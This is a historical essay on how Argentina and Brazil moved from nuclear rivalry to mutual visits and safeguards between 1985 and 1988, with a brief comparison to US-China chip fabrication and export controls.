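# From presidential visits to mutual nuclear safeguards: Argentina and Brazil, 1985–1991, and whether the United States and China could take similar steps with chip fabs

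## What had Argentina and Brazil built by 1985, and why did each worry the other?

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil ran the two most advanced nuclear programmes in Latin America, though neither ever built a nuclear weapon. Both had worked in secret on uranium enrichment at sites that outside inspectors had no right to enter. Both had also refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most states give up nuclear weapons. Between 1985 and 1991 their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants, and the two governments then agreed on a joint system of nuclear accounting, with inspectors from each country checking the other.

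The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil was much older than their nuclear programs. Carasales (1995), in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, traces it from the Spanish and Portuguese empires through the war of 1825–1828, which ended with Uruguay as a buffer state. The two countries have not fought each other since. Carasales, an Argentine ambassador, thought the nuclear contest came less from fear than from the need to keep up with a competitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear power, reserved a board seat for the most advanced nuclear country in each region. Argentina and Brazil took turns in their region's seat because there was no agreement on which was more advanced.

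Soldiers on both sides planned for war all the same. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) is the transcript of a 2012 meeting where retired diplomats and officials from the two countries went over declassified cables with historians. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, later Brazil's foreign minister, recalled that Brazilian officers trained for war with Argentina as the most likely conflict. Oscar Camilión, Argentina's ambassador to Brazil from 1976 to 1981, remembered that Argentina had a policy of not building roads in its border provinces because it feared a Brazilian occupation. Roberto Ornstein, a navy captain who later ran international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission, had once commanded the "Brazilian" fleet in an exercise that aimed to sink the Argentine navy. He added that armed forces need a likely enemy to justify their budgets.

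### Enrichment, safeguards and "peaceful" explosions

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. The same machines can produce both. An operator who has reached 4 per cent has done more than half the work of reaching 90, and mainly needs to connect the machines differently and either add more of them or run them for longer. Plutonium can also fuel a bomb. It builds up in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it out chemically.

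Safeguards are the accounting, measurement and inspection that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. In most countries, IAEA inspectors do this work. A government can accept safeguards only at chosen plants, often because a foreign supplier requires them as a condition of sale, or it can accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in the country. The NPT requires full-scope safeguards of every member without nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil accepted safeguards at the power reactors they had bought abroad, but not at the enrichment plants their own engineers had built. This broke no rule that either country had accepted, but outsiders had to take the owner's word for what the enrichment plants produced.

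Both countries also insisted on a right to peaceful nuclear explosions for civil engineering work such as digging canals or harbours. American and Soviet engineers had taken the idea seriously in the 1960s. But the same device could also destroy a city, and no technical test can distinguish a peaceful device from a weapon. India called its first nuclear test, in May 1974, a peaceful explosion.

### Two treaties and an American law

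The Brazilian National Security Council (1967) discussed Brazil's position at a meeting on 4 October 1967, attended by the president, the ministers and the service chiefs. Brazil was to join other non-nuclear states in defending peaceful nuclear explosions, which the council's staff imagined using to link river basins. The minister of mines and energy objected to a passage in the secret paper about training people and developing techniques in the armed forces, because readers might deduce that Brazil was preparing for the bomb. He said that reading was wrong and proposed adding a reference to peaceful applications. But according to the Digital Archive's *Brazilian Nuclear History*, several ministers at the meeting defended the possibility of using nuclear energy for security purposes in the future.

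Neither government considered the NPT fair. It let the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals and required everyone else to accept inspection. Argentine and Brazilian officials believed these rules would confine their countries to what Mallea and colleagues call the "global nuclear periphery" and benefit the established powers and their exporters.

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states concluded in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of the region, should have been easier to accept, because it did not allow some Latin American members to have nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others. Brazil signed and ratified it but declined to waive a clause that postponed its effect until every eligible state had joined. Cuba had neither signed nor ratified, so it was unclear when the treaty would take effect for Brazil. Argentina signed but did not ratify.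 According to Carasales, the objections to the treaty's control procedures were that they were intrusive, put commercial and technical secrets at risk, and entrusted special inspections to a regional agency that had no technical staff to carry them out. Both governments also interpreted the treaty as allowing peaceful nuclear explosions.

Staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty became harder in March 1978, when President Jimmy Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred American nuclear exports to countries without full-scope safeguards. Argentina was then building a research reactor for Peru, its first nuclear sale abroad, and the United States withheld the low-enriched uranium to fuel it. American officials also tried to stop Argentina from buying a third power reactor and a Swiss plant for making heavy water, which its type of reactor needs, unless it accepted full-scope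 safeguards. Brazil was already under pressure over a 1975 contract with West Germany that covered enrichment technology and, by Camilión's count, eight large reactors.

The Argentine officials at the Rio meeting described their enrichment plant as a reaction to Carter. The timing is consistent with this, since the project began in June 1978, three months after the law. The explanation fits Brazil less well. The Wilson Center describes a Brazilian plan from September 1974, more than two years before Carter took office, to acquire the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing, for civilian use. The American refusal to share the technology probably explains why Brazil developed it secretly and with its own engineers, but much less of why Brazil wanted it.

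### The Itaipu settlement and the 1980 agreement

While the two governments agreed about the NPT, they were quarrelling over the Paraná river. Brazil and Paraguay planned a huge hydroelectric dam at Itaipu, a few kilometres upstream of the Argentine border, and Argentina wanted a dam further down, at Corpus. If the water behind Corpus stood too high, it would flood the turbine chambers at Itaipu, but a lower level would give Argentina less electricity. Some influential Argentines also feared a "water bomb", meaning that Brazil could open Itaipu's gates and flood the plains downstream. Lampreia recalled that Brazil expected the dam to supply about 30 per cent of its energy and saw Argentina's efforts to stop it as almost a cause for war.

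Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a Brazilian diplomat who was working on energy at the time, remembered negotiators arguing over a 50-centimetre interval in the water level until they realised their margin of error was also 50 centimetres. The substance of the agreement was ready before General João Figueiredo became president of Brazil in March 1979. Figueiredo had lived in Argentina as a child, during his family's exile, and he wanted to settle the dispute within his first year. Argentina accepted the Brazilian plans, Brazil accepted Argentina as a signatory of the treaty governing the river works, and the three countries signed an agreement in October 1979.

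A nuclear agreement followed seven months later, after at least four failed attempts to draft one since 1967. On 17 May 1980, during the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian head of state since 1935, Figueiredo's government and that of General Jorge Videla agreed to cooperate on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy through exchanges of experts and joint research. Carasales thought the text similar to what other pairs of countries sign. It provided for no inspections, contained no promise to forgo weapons, and did not cover the enrichment projects that both governments were hiding. Both signatories were military dictatorships, which matters for later arguments about whether democracy brought the countries together. Cooperation then lost momentum as both governments turned to economic trouble and the return to civilian rule, and Argentina went to war with Britain over the Falkland Islands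 in 1982.

### The plants outside safeguards

The enrichment machines both countries built use uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed. Brazil's contract with Germany did not include the technology for making it, and France and Britain would not export it without full-scope safeguards. In June 1979 General Danilo Venturini, secretary-general of the National Security Council, sent the foreign minister a working group's findings on what to do. *Notice No. 135/79* (Venturini, 1979) reported that working through Nuclebrás, the state company in charge of the German deal, would cost less but would open the way to IAEA safeguards at the São Paulo research institute involved. The government instead chose an "autonomous project," which the group expected to give Brazil more bargaining power and perhaps, one day, technology to sell.

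By 1985 that choice had grown into what Brazilians came to call the parallel programme. Venturini described its parts to the president in the Brazilian National Security Council's top-secret *Memorandum, Information for the President of Brazil, No. 011/85* (1985), dated 21 February, a few weeks before the generals handed power to a civilian government.

| Project | Run by | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Ciclone | Navy | Enrichment by centrifuge, with a demonstration plant |
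| Remo | Navy | Nuclear propulsion for submarines |
| Solimões | Air force | Enrichment by laser; nuclear explosives "for peaceful purposes" |
| Atlantic | Army | Graphite reactor able to produce plutonium |
| Celeste | Nuclear energy commission | Reprocessing of fuel to extract plutonium |
| Procon | Nuclear energy commission | Uranium compounds for the other projects |

Together these projects covered both routes to bomb material and the explosive device itself. Venturini insisted that the work was peaceful and wanted it to stay compatible with Brazil's international commitments. This did little to limit the work while Brazil still claimed the right to peaceful nuclear explosions.

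Of these efforts, only the navy's succeeded, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). The navy built a laboratory-scale centrifuge plant in São Paulo and later the first module of an industrial plant at Iperó, in the same state. Either plant could have made weapon-grade uranium, but observers do not believe either did. Brazil also had outside help. Mallea and colleagues mention centrifuge parts and blueprints from Europe, small amounts of highly enriched uranium from China, and a trade of uranium for Iraqi oil that provided the core funding. According to the Wilson Center, China was possibly the most active nuclear supplier to developing countries in those years.

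Argentina put its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, a remote spot in Patagonia, and used gaseous diffusion. Compressors push uranium hexafluoride through porous membranes, and the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 get through a little more often. Each pass enriches the gas very little, so it has to go through many stages, and the compressors need a great deal of electricity.

The Argentine government made the plant public in November 1983, weeks before an elected president took office, and it told Brazil first. Bignone (1983), the last of the military presidents, wrote to Figueiredo on 18 November and presented enrichment as helping regional integration. Figueiredo (1983) replied from Dakar the same day, expressing great satisfaction and saying he knew that Argentina's intention, like Brazil's, was exclusively peaceful. He did not mention that Brazil's navy had enriched its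 first few milligrams of uranium the year before. *Folha de São Paulo* printed both letters the next day and reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a nuclear weapon.

Castro Neves, by then on the staff of the National Security Council, remembered that the news surprised Brasília. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) uses the word "sudden," which suggests that Washington had not expected it either. Then a diplomat at the Brazilian embassy in Buenos Aires looked into the power supply at Pilcaniyeu and concluded that it was too small to run the compressors for enrichment on any significant scale. This conclusion, reached without a visit to the plant, reassured Brazilian officials, but they still pushed their own enrichment work harder.

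### How far the worry went

Mallea and colleagues conclude that neither government seriously expected the other to be close to a bomb, and that the few officers who argued for a weapons programme failed to get one. Their evidence includes cables from the time as well as memories, but many of the memories come from retired diplomats with a stake in the cooperation being seen as a success. The editors warn that participants tended to make it sound smoother than it was. Other facts fit the conclusion less well. After Argentina lost the Falklands war, some of its officers discussed how nuclear weapons might help its claim to the islands. And about a month before the two countries' civilian presidents first met, in November 1985, Brazilian military aircraft twice left their planned routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

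The two countries had no agreed way to check each other's plants. The embassy's estimate was valid only for the plant as it stood in 1983, and a new power line would have made it out of date. The same method would have been of little use to Argentina, because centrifuges like the Brazilian navy's need only a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion does and are far easier to hide. Raúl Alfonsín, who became president of Argentina in December 1983, and José Sarney, who took office in Brazil in March 1985, inherited both the plants and the problem of checking them.

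### Chip factories

The United States and China have a similar difficulty with fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, because neither government has a right to inspect the other's. A fab's most important machine is the lithography scanner, which uses light to print circuit patterns on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, so extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners print the finest ones and deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners print the rest. The chips that train and run advanced AI systems hold tens of billions of transistors each, and the leading manufacturers rely on EUV to pack them that densely. One Dutch company, ASML, sells EUV scanners, and export controls that the Netherlands adopted under American pressure keep them from China. Chinese fabs therefore make fine patterns with DUV scanners by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more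 chips. Outsiders mostly estimate from a distance how many good chips these fabs produce, as the Brazilian diplomat did with Pilcaniyeu.

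## What did the presidents agree at Foz do Iguaçu in 1985, and what did Brazil refuse?

In August 1977, when the Carter administration was pressing Argentina and Brazil to accept full-scope safeguards, Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, visited Buenos Aires and Brasília. He proposed that the two countries instead give up nuclear explosives and inspect each other's nuclear plants. Americas Quarterly (2015) describes this as the first proposal of its kind. On 7 September Findley (1977), in *Letter from US Congressman Paul Findley to Brazilian Vice-President*, put the plan to Adalberto Pereira dos Santos, who was in Washington for the signing of the Panama Canal treaties. Findley made the offer in a personal capacity, according to the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*.

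Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the plan at once, while Argentina's foreign minister was optimistic about it. The American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, found the same division in November. Argentina agreed in principle to ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco and postpone a reprocessing plant if Brazil did the same, but Vance left Brasília without an agreement. Because Argentina's offers depended on Brazil, it risked little by making them, and they are weak evidence of how much inspection its generals would have accepted.

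### Brazil's proposal of 1984

Brazil made the next proposal on 3 December 1983, two weeks after Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium. Foreign Minister Ramiro Saraiva Guerreiro met Dante Caputo, who was about to become foreign minister in Alfonsín's government, and suggested a joint declaration that neither country intended to make nuclear explosives. The Wilson Center notes that this resembled Findley's plan, but Guerreiro proposed only the promise, without inspections. Both governments would still have had to give up their claim to peaceful nuclear explosions. In January 1984 an American official told the Argentine embassy in Washington that such a declaration would improve nuclear relations with the United States, even if neither country joined the NPT.

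In May 1984, Guerreiro's adviser Roberto Abdenur took the idea further with Jorge Sábato of the Argentine foreign ministry, stressing that he spoke only for himself. Castro Neves, the Brazilian diplomat on the National Security Council staff, called this a trial balloon, since nobody would be responsible if it failed. Alfonsín accepted the proposal. Figueiredo liked it too, but he consulted the agencies that ran Brazil's nuclear programme, which had doubts about the timing and how others might later interpret the text. Abdenur and Sábato expected their presidents to issue the declaration at a meeting that never took place.

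General Délio Jardim de Mattos, the Brazilian air force minister, proposed exploding a nuclear device on 14 March 1985, the day before the military handed over power. Castro Neves, who had to brief Figueiredo on the proposal, told Mallea and colleagues that the general admitted Brazil could not yet enrich uranium to explosive grade. The general wanted to use the highly enriched uranium from China, which filled one small container. Technicians thought this practically impossible, and Figueiredo dismissed it as "Délio's madness". The proposal helps to explain why the foreign ministry could not get every part of the government to renounce explosions.

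### Argentina's proposal of May 1985

In February 1985 Alfonsín returned to the idea of inspection and suggested a regional system of safeguards to Tancredo Neves, whom an electoral college had just chosen as Brazil's first civilian president in 21 years. In March he narrowed the proposal to Argentina and Brazil. Neves died before he could take office, so his vice-president, Sarney, had to reply. According to Rubens Ricupero, Sarney's diplomatic adviser, neither Neves nor Sarney had paid attention to nuclear policy before.

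Argentina's foreign ministry set out its case in a paper of 13 May. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* lists the paper's three aims. Argentina wanted to reassure both governments that neither was about to make nuclear explosives. It also wanted a system that protected each country's industrial secrets and did not hold back peaceful work, and it wanted the two nuclear industries to develop together. Caputo presented these ideas to Brazil's new foreign minister, Olavo Setúbal, in Buenos Aires on 20 and 21 May. Setúbal was receptive and promised to consult the rest of his government.

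Ornstein, of Argentina's atomic energy commission, recalled that his country also wanted to look more open to the rest of the world but would not accept full-scope safeguards, so an agreement with Brazil was the only option left. In a paper of 30 April, Brazilian diplomats likewise interpreted Alfonsín's idea as an attempt to legitimize Argentina's enrichment work and get the country back into the nuclear market.

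Reciprocal safeguards would have covered Brazil's parallel nuclear programme, and none of the agencies involved wanted its own work inspected. Castro Neves recalled that the navy was happy to safeguard the air force's programme, and the air force was happy to safeguard the nuclear energy commission's.

### The alarms of September and October

On 1 September 1985 the newspaper *Correio Braziliense* reported that General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, Sarney's army minister, favoured building a Brazilian bomb. He was said to believe that Argentina could test one at any time, and he asked for money for Brazil's programme. Rafael Vázquez, the Argentine ambassador, requested a meeting with Setúbal the next day. Two leading members of Brazil's Congress also spoke in favour of a bomb, while the energy minister and the head of the nuclear energy commission denied any military aim. Sarney said he would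 not allow a bomb. After telling Argentina what he would say, he told the United Nations General Assembly that the programme was entirely peaceful.

Brazilian officials later disagreed about how much the general's remarks had meant. His friend Lampreia said Leônidas would have pursued nuclear weapons if the choice had been his, but that few officers agreed with him. Castro Neves thought the army wanted a share of the nuclear budget, since its own reactor project had no funds and it ended up auctioning off the graphite. But the diplomat Sebastião do Rego Barros remembered a meeting in Sarney's first year where officers warned Setúbal that Brazil's ammunition would last five hours in a war with Argentina. Ornstein, listening in Rio, answered that Argentines had expected the Brazilians to walk to Buenos Aires. Leônidas may have been both sincerely worried and short of money, and the Argentine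 embassy could not easily tell which mattered more.

On 10 October a Brazilian air force plane bound for Puerto Montt, in Chile, left its route near Bariloche and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice. Argentina asked the Brazilian embassy for an explanation. Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, suspected that the air force had acted without the president's knowledge. Castro Neves also blamed someone in the air force, though not necessarily its commanders. He said Argentine military planes had also made unauthorised flights over the Anápolis air base and Angra dos Reis, the site of Brazil's nuclear power station. An aerial photograph could show a new building or power line at Pilcaniyeu, but not how highly the plant was enriching uranium. Alfonsín knew about the flight and the general's remarks, but according to Saracho he did not plan to raise either with Sarney.

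### Why Brazil preferred a working group

On 29 October, a month before the summit, Setúbal (1985), in *Memorandum from Foreign Minister Olavo Setúbal to President Sarney*, recommended a joint statement of peaceful purpose and a working group of diplomats and nuclear officials. Much of the memorandum concerns foreign suppliers. Brazil's nuclear energy commission was struggling to get American permission to import a measuring device, and in 1984 France had demanded unacceptable conditions for the sale of some compressors. Setúbal blamed these difficulties on Argentina and Brazil's refusal to accept international control of their independent programmes. He wanted to show that the two countries were on good terms without appearing to give in to foreign pressure. Regular meetings in Brasília and Buenos Aires, with press coverage, would also make rumours of a nuclear rivalry harder to sustain.

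Brazilian diplomats set out their negotiating position in more detail in the Brazilian Ministry of Foreign Relations' *Information for the Meeting on Nuclear Issues with Argentine Authorities* (1985), dated 8 November. They thought Argentina had the advantage because it had two working nuclear power stations and had probably mastered enrichment. They expected Argentina to press for concrete results because it owed German banks about 1.8 billion dollars for its nuclear programme and needed to stay close to supplier countries. The result they most expected was a system of reciprocal visits, which Alfonsín had suggested earlier that year.

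The diplomats wanted to avoid even that. They argued that if the two governments announced they were negotiating visits, outsiders would press them for more. They cited an American mission that had gone to India and Pakistan in September and tried to force the two countries into nuclear talks. They advised keeping the working group in reserve and offering it as a counter-proposal. Brazil was refusing to discuss visits in public, and was far from accepting inspectors with a right to take measurements.

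The two delegations met in Brasília on 12 November. Argentina brought a draft declaration whose fourth clause provided for "a system of mutual guarantees" of peaceful use (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Brazil-Argentina Foz do Iguaçu Joint Declaration on Regional Nuclear Policy*, 1985). The Argentines argued that this system would prove that both countries had ruled out the bomb, without the limitations of the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco. They added that it would still allow nuclear propulsion, which mattered to Brazil's navy and its submarine project.

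The Brazilians accepted these arguments as valid but feared that an announcement would increase outside pressure and reduce their room for manoeuvre. In its report on the meeting, *Memorandum to President Sarney, 'Brazil-Argentina. Cooperation on Nuclear Affairs.'* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1985), the foreign ministry told Sarney that the consequences of mutual guarantees "may not be completely predictable". The ministry, the National Security Council and the nuclear energy commission thought the system might be premature, and they wanted to study how it would affect Brazil's "relative parity" with Argentina.

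Brazil probably also refused because a system that covered every facility would have required it to declare its navy's centrifuges. Castro Neves recalled that Sarney received a full report on the secret programme soon after taking office, when the centrifuges were already running in São Paulo. Brazil did not announce that it could enrich uranium until 1987. The papers of October and November 1985 do not give secrecy as a reason for refusing, but it fits Castro Neves's recollection that the agencies disliked inspection.

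### The declaration, clause by clause

The presidents met on 29 and 30 November 1985 in the neighbouring border towns of Puerto Iguazú and Foz do Iguaçu. They opened a bridge between the two countries and named it after Tancredo Neves, according to the summit's general statement, the *Declaração do Iguaçu* (1985). They put their nuclear agreement in a separate document, as Argentina had suggested. Argentina's and Brazil's ambassadors to the United Nations later asked the secretary-general to circulate the signed text, which is included in their letter (Muñiz and Maciel, 1986, *Letter dated 22 January 1986 from the Permanent Representatives*).

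| Part of the text | Argentine draft | Signed declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble on cooperation | It multiplies the benefits of nuclear energy | It also prepares both countries for growing problems in the supply of nuclear equipment and materials |
| Clause 1 | Commitment to exclusively peaceful purposes | The same |
| Clause 2 | Close cooperation in areas that both choose | The same |
| Clause 3 | Hope of extending cooperation to other Latin American countries | The same |
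| Clause 4 | System of mutual guarantees covering materials, equipment and facilities | Joint working group under the two foreign ministries |
| Next step | A meeting, with its level and date left blank | First meeting of the group within 120 days |

Clause 1 was the only promise about what either country would do with its plants. The Argentine draft had the presidents declare it, but in the signed text they "reiterate" it, presenting it as an existing commitment. The clause did not rule out a "peaceful" nuclear explosion. Argentina had wanted an explicit renunciation in May, and Brazil had suggested one in 1983, but neither the November draft nor the signed declaration contains one.

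Clauses 2 and 3 set no projects or dates. The preamble's new wording about supply problems matches Setúbal's complaints. He had also hoped that the declaration would condemn the spread of nuclear weapons and assert an unrestricted right to nuclear technology, but the signed text does neither.

In clause 4 the presidents gave the working group three tasks: to improve nuclear relations between the two countries, to help develop their technology, and to establish "mechanisms to safeguard the prevailing interests of peace, security and development in the region". "Safeguard" here has its ordinary meaning of "protect", and the clause does not mention accounts of nuclear material, measurements or access to a plant. But Argentina could bring mutual inspection to the group as a possible mechanism, and Brazil had promised on 12 November to study the idea.

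The declaration set a deadline only for the group's first meeting. It did not require either government to list its plants, admit a visitor or stop any work, and it had no provision for ratification or for settling disputes. Argentina could not use it to find out whether Brazil had a working enrichment plant or how highly that plant enriched uranium. Brazil knew where Pilcaniyeu was but gained no new right to see what went on inside. The two governments gained a regular channel for asking questions about nuclear matters, but neither had to allow its answers to be checked.

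### The visit to Itaipu

During the summit Alfonsín visited the Itaipu dam with Sarney. According to Saracho, who flew in with him, Alfonsín offered to go there on his arrival, to show that the dispute over the dam was finished. Ricupero remembered that Sarney always described the visit as his own idea, but thought Alfonsín had probably mentioned it and Sarney had seized on it.

The gesture mattered somewhat after the long quarrel over the river, although the 1979 agreement had already settled that dispute. Brazil learned nothing from it about Argentina's nuclear plants. Saracho believed that the visit created the confidence to move forward on other issues, including the nuclear one. It can have had little effect on the wording of the nuclear declaration, because Brazil had proposed the working group more than two weeks earlier. It more likely influenced what the presidents were willing to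 do afterwards.

### The working group in 1986

The 120 days ended on 30 March 1986. The two nuclear energy commissions identified areas for cooperation in April, but Mallea and colleagues date the group's creation to July, so the governments seem to have missed the deadline. The group met about every four months. Saracho found it slow because the Brazilian agencies disagreed with each other and Argentina dealt mainly with Brazil's foreign ministry, which did not run the enrichment plants. Ornstein recalled that some Argentines wanted to go faster, while his colleagues at the atomic energy commission knew the difficulties in Brazil and preferred to be patient. He thought the group's greatest success was getting the two countries to take common positions in international meetings, which was close to what Setúbal had wanted.

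In July 1986, three months after the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded, Alfonsín and Sarney signed an agreement on economic integration with twelve protocols. Protocol 11 provided for prompt notice of nuclear accidents and for mutual help in a nuclear or radiological emergency. It was more specific than anything in the 1985 declaration, because it named an event that one government had to report to the other. But each government would be reporting on its own plants, and the protocol did not require it to report enriching uranium to weapon grade if no accident occurred.

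The presidents signed another nuclear agreement, Protocol 17, in December 1986. It defined areas for joint work, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The working group became a permanent committee in April 1988. By then, each president had visited the other country's enrichment plant.

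## What could the presidential visits to the enrichment plants show?

On 8 August 1986, ten days after Alfonsín and Sarney signed their integration agreement in Buenos Aires, *Folha de São Paulo* reported that Brazil was preparing a site for a nuclear test. The newspaper had learned of two large shafts at an air force testing ground in the Serra do Cachimbo, in the south of the Amazonian state of Pará, and reported that the air force had drilled them for nuclear explosions. Between July 1987 and November 1988 the two presidents toured three nuclear plants that no outside inspector had a right to enter, but they did not visit Cachimbo.

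### Brazil's answer about the shafts

The Argentine foreign ministry asked the Brazilian embassy for an explanation. Brazil replied with a non-paper, an unsigned note that lets a government explain itself without a formal commitment. According to Mallea and colleagues, Brazil described the shafts as storage for nuclear waste and blamed the secrecy on environmental groups that opposed it. Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at the ministry, recalled that relations were very good at the time and that Argentina asked for nothing more.

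The explanation was probably untrue, or at least out of date. Castro Neves, the Brazilian diplomat on the National Security Council staff, had visited Cachimbo in 1984 and 1985. He said that drillers from a state minerals company had struck a large body of underground water, lost their equipment in it and concluded that the site was unsuitable for waste. Ornstein said that Argentina's atomic energy commission would not have chosen such a place either.

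Castro Neves did not believe that the site was meant for either nuclear tests or waste storage. He had seen none of the equipment that either would need, and he thought that starting a weapons programme with the testing ground was like building a house from the roof. But the air force minister who proposed a nuclear explosion for March 1985 had admitted that Brazil could not yet enrich uranium to explosive grade, so his service could also have drilled test shafts too early.

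Ornstein remembered "some bewilderment" in Argentina but no major concern, because nothing suggested that a test was near. He thought the shafts were left over from a project that one of the armed services had started on its own. But at a 1996 workshop in Israel, nobody challenged the claim that the news had seriously worried officials and scientists in both countries. The workshop was closer to the events, and by 2012 the retired officials had more reason to remember the cooperation as smooth.

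In September 1986 the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* reported similar shafts in Argentina, and the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission denied that they were for nuclear tests. In November *Folha* reported that Argentina already had enough plutonium for a bomb. Sarney had ordered in September that Brazil's programme serve only peaceful purposes. In 2005 he told an interviewer that he had also ordered the closure of Cachimbo and that the military had disobeyed him. Castro Neves thought Sarney was making his own role look better than it was, because Sarney had received a report that mentioned the shafts when he took office. Sarney's successor sealed one of them in 1990.

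### Sarney at Pilcaniyeu, July 1987

Technicians from the two nuclear commissions visited each other's laboratories well before the presidents did. In December 1986 Brazil invited Argentine specialists to the institute in São Paulo where the navy ran its first centrifuges, but none of the witnesses in Rio said whether the guests saw the centrifuges. That month Alfonsín and Sarney issued a declaration that, according to a summary in Nuclear Engineering International, described nuclear cooperation as an important way to build mutual confidence.

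Ricupero, Sarney's diplomatic adviser, recalled that officials were already using the phrase "confidence building" and looking for new ways to achieve it. A confidence-building measure is a step that makes a rival's activities or intentions easier to understand without limiting its forces or programmes.

Alfonsín invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, the enrichment plant in Patagonia. Americas Quarterly places the invitation at the 1985 summit, while the Wilson Center says he made it after the Cachimbo report, knowing that Pilcaniyeu worried Brazil. The timing affects what he may have wanted from the invitation. Nicholas Wheeler, one of the editors of the transcript, asked Saracho whether it was a way of getting Brazil to open its own plants after the news about the shafts.

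Saracho said that reciprocity and security were among the reasons but not the main ones. Alfonsín belonged to the Group of Six, leaders from Argentina, India, Mexico, Tanzania, Sweden and Greece who were calling on the superpowers to disarm, and he felt that Argentina had to set an example. Saracho also admitted that he and his colleagues had speculated that Brazil would return the gesture.

The Brazilians drew the same conclusion. Castro Neves recalled that their first reaction to the invitation was "we will have to open Aramar", meaning the navy's nuclear centre at Iperó, in São Paulo state. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, objected. According to Mallea and colleagues, he feared that once the two countries began opening their facilities, the pressure for more openness would keep growing.

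Castro Neves gave a less flattering explanation, saying that Nazareth did not mind the Argentines coming but was worried about his position at home, where a government review had proposed splitting his commission into a regulator and a research body. Nazareth was not at the Rio meeting to give his own account, and both motives may have been real. The objection was accurate as a forecast, since by the end of 1990 the two governments had agreed to account for all their nuclear material and to inspect each other.

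Sarney accepted anyway. He flew to Bariloche in July 1987 with about a hundred people and toured Pilcaniyeu with Alfonsín in bitter cold. The two presidents also ate a meal together at the plant. Saracho, who helped to organise the visit, said that the Argentine technicians answered their guests' questions. Ornstein, who was also there, thought that the presidents and some of their companions did not understand much of the technical explanation.

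On 17 July the presidents signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy at Viedma, the capital of the same province. Their diplomats circulated it at the United Nations in the *Letter dated 7 August 1987 from the Chargés d'affaires a.i* (1987). According to Mallea and colleagues, the presidents agreed to curb secrecy in their nuclear programmes, and Sarney invited Alfonsín to visit Brazil's facilities in return. Brazil had not yet announced that it could enrich uranium.

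### Ricupero's mission, September 1987

Seven weeks later Sarney sent Ricupero to Buenos Aires to tell Alfonsín that Brazil had mastered enrichment, before announcing it publicly. Sarney chose a member of his own staff over a foreign ministry diplomat to make the message personal. Ricupero went with the Brazilian ambassador to the presidential residence at Olivos, where Alfonsín read the message, thanked him and chatted with him about the coming Argentine elections.

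The gesture resembled one by Argentina's last military president, who wrote to Figueiredo in November 1983 before announcing Pilcaniyeu. Jorge Sábato, who was in charge of nuclear issues at the Argentine foreign ministry, publicly called the Brazilian programme "absolutely legitimate". Ornstein said his colleagues at the atomic energy commission found the news entirely natural and thought Brazil had been sensible to choose centrifuges. Ricupero believed Brazil could make concessions more easily once it no longer seemed to be behind.

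Alfonsín learned little that was new from this. Castro Neves said that Brazil's centrifuges had started operating around the beginning of 1982 and that eight were running when Argentina announced Pilcaniyeu. Sarney had known about them since his first weeks in office, and could have told Alfonsín at any of their three meetings in 1985 and 1986 or during their visit to Pilcaniyeu. Brazil showed some consideration by telling Alfonsín a little before everyone else, but it did so only after deciding to publish the news, and it still chose what to announce and when.

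In the same month, the two countries had a chance to use the nuclear accident protocol they had signed in 1986. In the Brazilian city of Goiânia, people broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and spread its radioactive caesium. Ornstein recalled that Argentina immediately sent two specialists in the effects of radiation on people and one in radioactive waste, who worked for a long time with the staff of Brazil's nuclear commission. Brazil let foreign experts in because it needed them, and it could not have kept the emergency secret.

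### Alfonsín at Aramar, April 1988

Some Brazilians kept talking about the bomb. In November 1987 a retired colonel who advised the nuclear energy commission said publicly that Brazil might one day need a nuclear device for its security. The navy minister, Admiral Henrique Saboia, replied that his service was working on submarine propulsion, not weapons.

The Argentines had "profound doubt" that the navy would let them in, Ornstein said at the Rio meeting 24 years later, and he asked how it had reacted. Castro Neves told him that neither Saboia nor Othon Luiz Pinheiro da Silva, the officer who ran the centrifuge programme, had objected. Some of the naval engineers below them had grumbled about foreigners looking at their work.

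Alfonsín went to Iperó on 8 April 1988, and the two presidents started up the first unit of the enrichment plant. Some accounts give the wrong date or place. Americas Quarterly and an essay printed with the transcript put the visit in 1986, the essay also places it in Resende, and the Wilson Center gives April 1998. The joint declaration that the presidents signed that day confirms the date and place. Their ambassadors sent it to the United Nations in *Carta de fecha 10 de mayo de 1988 dirigida al Secretario General* (1988).

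In the declaration, the presidents call Sarney's visit to Pilcaniyeu a highly significant gesture and say Alfonsín's visit to Aramar was of fundamental importance. They mention additional visits by technicians to both plants. They present the plants as evidence that their peoples could develop advanced technology by their own means, and they reaffirm an "inalienable right" to develop their nuclear programmes for peaceful purposes without restrictions. So the presidents used the visits both to reassure each other's countries and to publicise what each country had built against the wishes of foreign suppliers. Saracho said that the international press had covered the visits very positively, which was basically what Argentina wanted.

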